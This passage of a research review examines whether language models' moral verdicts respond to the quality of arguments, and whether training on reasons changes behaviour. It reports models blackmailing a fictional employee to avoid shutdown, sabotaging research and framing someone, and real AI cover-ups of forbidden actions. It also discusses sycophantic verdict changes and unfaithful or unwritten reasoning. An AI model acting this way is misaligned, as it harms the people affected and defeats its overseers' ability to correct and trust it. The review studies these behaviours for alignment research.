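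On average, models abandoned 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes, the highest rate among the 57 subjects. The rate was 74.1% for moral scenarios and 20.9% for elementary mathematics, the lowest of all. A model can check an argument about a sum by redoing the sum, but it has less to check against when the question is moral.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so every change of answer was a mistake. They did not test whether a model with a wrong answer would accept a good argument for the right one. Qwen3.5-35B's 17.5% could therefore mean that it is good at spotting bad arguments, or that it rarely changes its answer in response to any argument.

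### Arguments against a moral verdict

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model answered on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different point on the scale.

Models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between their position and the one an argument recommended when the two were one or two points apart, but only 7% to 24% when they were four or more points apart. In 157 trials at the longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position. Weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain the effect of distance. Another model rated all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, and controlling for those ratings changed the effect by only 3% to 19%.

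Whether a model adopted a position also depended on who was said to hold it. When the prompt presented a position GPT-4o had not originally favoured as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-4o adopted it 91% of the time. The rate was 44% when the prompt attributed the position to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much less susceptible, but they were still influenced more by their own supposed answer than by another AI's. After adopting such a position, most of the models kept it in 26% to 47% of cases even when they read an argument for their original view.

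In another experiment, each model argued with three copies of itself. The five more capable models mostly held their position when two of the three copies disagreed. When all three disagreed, these models gave up their position 41.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the two less capable models. Wang and Koch point out that closeness, ownership and the number of opponents are not evidence, and argue that models should respond to the strength of reasons instead.

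A smaller test suggests that some models give too much weight to authority when their moral verdicts are challenged. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, challenged 40 pieces of moral reasoning by Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Half kept to one ethical theory throughout and half switched between theories. The models changed or modified their verdicts in 68.3% of challenges to the consistent reasoning and 88.3% of challenges to the reasoning that switched. When the reasoning was consistent, an appeal to authority succeeded 95% of the time, while an argument about consequences succeeded 40% of the time. An authority's opinion may be some evidence, but it hardly deserves more than twice the influence of an argument. Each of these two percentages comes from only 20 cases.

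A model can also keep its stated position while its actions change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other for ten rounds on moral dilemmas and on requests that one model would accept and another refuse. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. On these tasks, the two models' actions changed at nearly the same rate, 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude, so a test of stated positions alone would have made Claude look much more stable than GPT-5.

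People change their moral verdicts too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 people arguments that ChatGPT had written against their answers to two trolley problems. About 32% reversed their judgement on diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% on pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Those who had been less confident were more likely to reverse. Some people would probably have changed their answers without seeing any argument, so these percentages may overstate the arguments' effect.

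### Good and bad reasons to change a verdict

Suppose one juror switches from guilty to not guilty because another juror points out that the defendant's train arrived after the burglary, and a second switches because everyone else wants to go home. Counting changed votes would not distinguish the two, although only the first juror responded to evidence about the burglary. A revision is warranted if a consideration that bears on the verdict caused it. A verdict that changes for any other reason, such as the order of the options or the number of people who disagree, is unstable. A warranted revision can be a sign that a value is grounded, because a decision should change when the reason behind it no longer applies.

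Warranted revision and instability can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, a man's girlfriend asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine often gives her severe anxiety, so he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. He ended the post by asking whether he had been wrong to question her. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

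This might be reasonable, since a man who is certain he was right may be less likely to listen to her next time. But the models mostly gave other reasons. Claude called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek said he had failed to respect her autonomy. These reasons applied equally to the original story, where he had also questioned her choice of tea, so they can't explain why the verdict changed.

A steady verdict is just as ambiguous. Developers train models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If that training rewards a model for keeping its answer whatever the user says, the model may learn to resist good arguments as well as bad ones. This would look like conviction from the outside, but it would be a poor substitute, because moral progress sometimes requires a large change of view, as when an argument persuaded a slaveholder that slavery was wrong.

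It is also easy to make a model look steady. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, and reversals caused by reordering the options fell from 14.3% to 2.1%. This worked better than training the model to argue well. But the examples also made the model easier to lead with a slanted description of the situation. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 29.0% of everyday advice cases, up from 5.2%.

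For some factual questions, a tester can calculate how much a model ought to change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and then showed them advice from a source with a stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its original answer should become:

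(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Under this calculation, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. The models in the study gave opposing advice markedly more weight than supporting advice, which the calculation does not justify. Moral arguments have no accuracy rate to put into the formula, so a tester has to compare stronger arguments with weaker ones.

### Varying the quality of the argument

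Suppose a nurse gave a patient slightly too much of a drug, which did no harm, and asks a model whether to tell the patient. The patient's notes include a written request not to hear about harmless errors. The model recommends telling the patient. A tester then continues the conversation in three different ways, repeating each many times from this same point.

1. The tester asks the question again without giving an argument.
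2. The tester gives a weak argument, that other nurses on the ward rarely mention such errors.
3. The tester gives a strong argument, that the main reason for telling patients is to respect their wishes, and this patient has said what they want.

The two arguments should be equally long and equally well written, and neither should come with a claim about who wrote it. The request is in the notes from the start, so the strong argument adds no new fact. It only explains why one of the existing facts matters. The most useful measure is how much more often the strong argument changes the verdict:

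response to reasons = share changed by the strong argument − share changed by the weak one

These invented results show how four models might differ.

| Model | Asked again | Weak argument | Strong argument | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 4% | 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| Gives way to almost anything | 4% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Hardly ever moves | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
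| Has no settled verdict | 40% | 42% | 45% | 3 points |

A test that used only weak arguments would rate the model that hardly ever changes its verdict as the best of the four. The only model whose verdict depends much on the quality of the argument would look slightly less reliable.

A model might also keep its verdict because it has a reason that outweighs the counterargument. In the nurse's case, that reason might be that hospitals must disclose every error to keep the public's trust. The tester should therefore use arguments that change the minds of people who share the value and started with the same verdict. Other cases should have strong arguments for telling the patient, so that a model with a general leaning towards secrecy doesn't pass by accident.

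Deciding which arguments are strong is the hardest part. Picking the ones that change the most answers would be circular. Nikeghbal and colleagues built a set of arguments this way, and it raised the average rate of abandoned answers from 50.2% to 61.5%. Every argument in the set supported a wrong answer.

Models may not be reliable judges of argument strength either. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments about oil drilling and a proposed US immigration law that earlier research had classed as strong or weak. Most of the models' ratings did not reflect the difference. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a small model to judge pairs of arguments. Where it reached a steady verdict, it agreed with people on 93.3% of pairs in which they strongly preferred one argument, but on only 55.0% of pairs that they rated almost equally. A tester would do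 best to have people rate the arguments and to use only pairs whose ratings are far apart.

If the strong argument changes the model's verdict, the tester can check why by asking about a second patient who made no such request. A model whose verdict changed because of the first patient's wishes should still recommend telling the second. If it now recommends silence in both cases, the argument has made it favor withholding information in general. The tester should also let the model send or withhold the message to the patient, since Geng and colleagues found that a model's actions can change more than its stated views.

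## Whether training on reasons makes them govern behaviour

In Maio and Olson's second experiment, people who had received arguments for a value kept their ratings steady when they later analysed their reasons. Developers can also train a language model on such arguments, but most of them are already in the human writing it was trained on, so it has little need for more. If training on reasons helps, it probably does so by connecting the model's behaviour to arguments it can already produce.

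Developers may want to teach a model the reasons for a value so that it acts on the value in more situations, or they may want its explanations to match its conduct, whatever that conduct is. These aims are separate, because a model could behave honestly in every situation but explain its behaviour inaccurately, or flatter a user and admit it.

### Teaching a model why blackmail is wrong

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, which shows that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

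*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to compare ways of training Claude to behave better. The experiments mostly used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before the tests became public and so could not have included descriptions of them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

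The researchers had Claude invent thousands of tempting situations like those in the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training the model on the transcripts. The model resisted in all of these transcripts too, but it discussed its ethical obligations more. After this training, the rate fell to about 3%.

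Another dataset was much less like the tests. In each conversation, a user asked Claude for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude wrote these conversations in stages.

1. It invented a difficult situation based on one section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude.
2. It drafted the user's request and then improved it.
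3. It wrote a reply, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, showing good behaviour | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning as well | 3% |
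| The same, with almost three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |

The advice conversations did as well as the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as much text. (Kutasov and colleagues' summary gives the final rate as zero, but their account of the rewriting step implies about 1%.)

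The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice it had written itself, so it could already produce these reasons, at least when given the constitution and a chance to revise. Before the extra training, it could have explained why blackmail is wrong and still have blackmailed Kyle. This case illustrates how little a sound argument shows about conduct, and suggests that training can narrow the gap between them.

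### Transfer to different situations

A model trained on thousands of scenarios about being tempted to act dishonestly at work may learn to recognise such scenarios. It would then pass a test full of them even if honesty had no influence on its behaviour elsewhere. Recognising the training scenarios helps less when a model is trained on examples of advising people and then tested on how it acts when it controls an email account itself. A model is therefore more likely to pass this kind of test if it has acquired the value than if it has not, whereas it is about equally likely to write a fluent essay on honesty in either case.

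Broader tests gave similar results. Training on the test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two released models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

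Transfer shows that the training changed something general, but not that the reasons caused the change, because at least three other explanations remain.

Variety in the training data might account for part of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools the task didn't need to ordinary training conversations and varied the standing instructions. These changes alone made the model improve faster on the three tests. The advice conversations drew on many sections of the constitution, so they may have helped by covering more ground. However, variety of subject matter can't explain why the versions with and without the final rewriting had results of 1% and 19% respectively, because both started from the same kinds of situation.

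The training may also have changed what the replies recommended. An instruction to be transparent and defer to humans affects what a model does as well as how it argues. In one transcript written under such an instruction, the model planned to document the problem and object through proper channels. Training on this text teaches a model what to do instead of giving in to temptation, which training on a bare refusal does not. Rewriting the advice to fit the constitution could have had the same effect.

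The last explanation is a general shift in persona, the character a model adopts when it writes. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in the research sabotage test when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it gave the AI another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. If so, any training that made it expect an AI to be decent might help, even training that gave no reasons.

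A model can adopt a persona and still have grounded values. Its values would be grounded if it kept up a scrupulous character who weighs reasons and acts on them, but not if it became decent only when someone called it Claude.

### Documents about good behaviour

Anthropic also tried training models on documents instead of conversations. Some of the documents explained Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably that narrated how the characters reached their decisions. The stories were not about blackmail, and many depicted ordinary awkward conversations. Training on a large collection of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

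A model might learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. That is encouraging, but more training could raise all three scores even if knowing the reasons had no effect. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. They had apparently learned some facts about Claude's values that they did not fully apply to themselves.

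The stories can't be used to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of persona either, because they supplied both. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AIs as kind and ethical might have been enough.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the choice of documents made little difference.

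In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it's hard to say which difference mattered, and OpenAI calls its findings early. Still, the results show that an improvement from training on documents about good behaviour may not last or spread.

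Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, so the assessment comes from inside the company and covers methods it was still using. Lindsey also mentions real misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking aimed at real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

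The two accounts are compatible, because an advice dataset can work better than the alternatives and still leave many situations uncovered. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training transfers further than other training, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in situations nobody has tried.

### OpenAI's turn towards judgement

OpenAI has also tried to get models to reason from written principles. In 2024 it described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering, though knowing the policies helps less in cases they don't cover.

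OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, deals with cases that no instruction covers. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in such cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI has also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles. These statements are evidence of what a second developer hopes to achieve, but not that the training works.

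Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the new examples will teach judgement. In many of them, several considerations all favour the same reply, so they don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. For example, a model that learns to refuse a request that is illegal, dangerous and dishonest doesn't learn which of the three mattered.

The blackmail test has the same limitation. Blackmailing Kyle is cruel, dishonest, illegal and an abuse of private information, and it defies the company's decision. A model trained on any one of these reasons should not blackmail him, so we can't tell from good behaviour on the test which reason had an effect, or whether any did.

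### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Other researchers have tried to make explanations more accurate without changing the behaviour they explain. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning helps an observer predict its answer to a related question.

1. The researchers make pairs of related questions. In one version, the two questions are identical except that one contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion.
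2. The model reasons about both questions and answers them.
3. A simulator, which is another language model, reads the reasoning and answer for one question and predicts the answer to the other. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it, making up to ten attempts to find a version that lets the simulator predict correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. The loop then repeats from the second step.

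With hints, the simulator's task amounts to detecting whether the hint changed the answer. Accuracy would be a misleading score for this. The training hints changed 35% of one model's answers to a set of exam questions, so a simulator that never reported any influence would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that never reports influence has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is also zero.

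Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model also became more open about hints it had not seen in training. Telling a model how the researchers would test its explanations helped much less. Hase and Potts tried different prompts on two models, and for the larger one, the best prompt still fell 25 points short of training.

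When Hase and Potts trained on general questions instead of hints, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two settings used separate training runs, so this smaller gain doesn't measure transfer from hints to general questions. They found no transfer between the two settings.

The two gains are also on different scales, but that explains only a little of the gap between them. If hints changed 35% of answers, a rise in recall from 12% to 87% would by itself add about 26 points to accuracy (0.75 × 35), far more than 2 points.

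The main reason is probably that hints are easy to explain. The researchers know what the hint was, and one sentence admitting its influence gives the simulator the information it needs. With hints, the model's rewriting almost always succeeded. A general question might be changed to ask about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely, or about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The reasoning then helps only if it contains something that applies to a question the model hasn't seen. On these questions, rewriting succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time. Hase and Potts had kept only pairs on which the simulator disagreed with the model about the correct answer, so the simulator could not rely on its own knowledge.

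Even the small gain didn't always come from better explanations. On everyday moral and legal questions, the model's answers became easier to predict from its first answer alone. On questions about justice, the reasoning became only slightly more useful, adding 3 points to the simulator's accuracy after training, compared with 1.5 before.

The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour had a similar limit. They learned to judge particular edits but not to name causes unprompted.

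Training also did less to make the model admit to some kinds of hints. Training Qwen3-235B on hints that recommended an answer raised its score on such hints from 34% to 72%. Separate training on hints against an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect, raised its score on those hints only from 53% to 57%. This gap may matter in moral discussions, which contain many considerations against an action.

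### A doughnut and an honest flatterer

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, taken from a collection of moral questions, a woman ate the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and then teased him about it. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is no.

Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answered yes when the user gave no opinion. When the user thought the answer was no, the model noted this and answered no, but it justified the answer by calling eating the doughnut minor and never said that the user's opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. It then answered no.

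The explanation is far better, but the verdict is just as sycophantic. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method does not specify what a model ought to rely on. Sycophancy is less of a problem when the explanation reveals it, because users can see how their opinion affected the answer and discount it accordingly. But the reasons about the husband's doughnut still did not control the verdict.

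Reading a model's explanations may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even if training makes a model's written reasoning more accurate, the model can still do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Training for consistency

If a model's explanation and conduct disagree, a developer can change either. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose treating both as a single problem of self-consistency. Ordinary training judges each reply on its own. They would also score groups of related replies with a function φ, which equals 0 when the replies fit together and −1 when they don't. Training would then maximise:

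ordinary training score + λ × average φ

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The formula must include the ordinary score, because otherwise a model could become perfectly consistent by saying nothing useful.

φ can work like a test of whether a model's stated reasons drive its decisions. If a model says it refused a refund because the customer had no receipt, the developer changes the case so that the customer has one and asks again. The pair scores 0 if the stated reason accounts for both decisions and −1 if it doesn't. Repeating this over many cases would reward a model for giving reasons that still account for its decisions when the facts change.

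The formula doesn't determine whether training should change the model's stated reason or its behaviour. Suppose a model says it refuses refunds because of missing receipts, but it really refuses customers who write rudely. Training could make it admit to penalising rudeness, which Pres and colleagues call self-description. Training could also make it stop penalising rudeness and start checking receipts, which they call self-alignment. Either change would produce a score of 0, but only self-alignment would make the stated reason govern refund decisions.

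Consistency does not guarantee good conduct. A model that says it favours the rich and always does so is consistent. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study it. They also accept that the method could make a model rigid when it should respond to context. Their paper argues for the approach but does not test it on a model, so evidence about whether it works has to come from elsewhere.

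### Same verdicts, different reasons

To test whether reasons themselves change behaviour, a researcher could train several copies of a model on the same verdicts and vary only the reasons. Suppose the model works for a public library, and people ask it for members' home addresses. In every training case, the member has not agreed to share the address and the person asking seems threatening, so the right answer is always to refuse.

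- One copy learns that it should refuse because the member has not agreed.
- Another learns that it should refuse because the person asking might hurt the member.
- A third sees the same refusals with equally long and thoughtful arguments about something else, such as why libraries should open on Sundays.
- A fourth sees the refusals alone.

All four copies should do equally well on new cases like these. Cases where the reasons support different answers are informative. In one, a member has agreed to share their address, but the person asking has threatened them. In another, a member has not agreed, but the person asking is a harmless old friend who wants to post a birthday card. These invented results show what an effect of reasons would look like.

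| Reasons in training | Refusals when the member agreed but the asker is dangerous | Refusals when the member did not agree but the asker is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The member's agreement | 60% | 90% |
| The member's safety | 95% | 40% |
| Irrelevant reasons | 85% | 70% |
| None | 85% | 70% |

The copy trained on agreement still refuses most of the dangerous requests, because its earlier training also taught it to avoid harm. What matters is that the two sets of reasons push the copies in opposite directions. The size of the effect is the difference between the two cases for one copy minus the same difference for the other:

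(90 − 60) − (40 − 95) = 85 points

A more scrupulous persona would not produce this pattern. It might raise refusals, but it would do so in both copies, leaving the difference between them close to zero. More varied training data would not produce it either, since all the copies see the same situations. If the copy with irrelevant reasons refused more often than the copy with none, thoughtful-sounding text would have an effect of its own.

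The copies could still have learned narrow rules, such as "check for agreement before giving out an address", so the researcher should add a task with no addresses in it. For example, a visitor might ask to see the latest work when the model has found a colleague's unfinished report in a shared folder. Sharing it would hurt nobody, but the colleague has not agreed. If the copy trained on agreement asks the colleague and the copy trained on safety sends the report without asking, training on reasons has affected behaviour in a situation that the verdicts never covered. Each copy should act before it writes any explanation, so that the explanation can't influence its choice.

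Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with test-like cases comes close to two of these four conditions, since it compared good behaviour alone with good behaviour plus ethical reasoning. Adding a set of transcripts with irrelevant reasons would show how much of the extra improvement depended on what the reasoning was about. Cases where the reasons conflict would also have to replace blackmail. The experiment would not need to be large, since the advice conversations that worked so well totalled only about three million tokens, or word-sized pieces of text.
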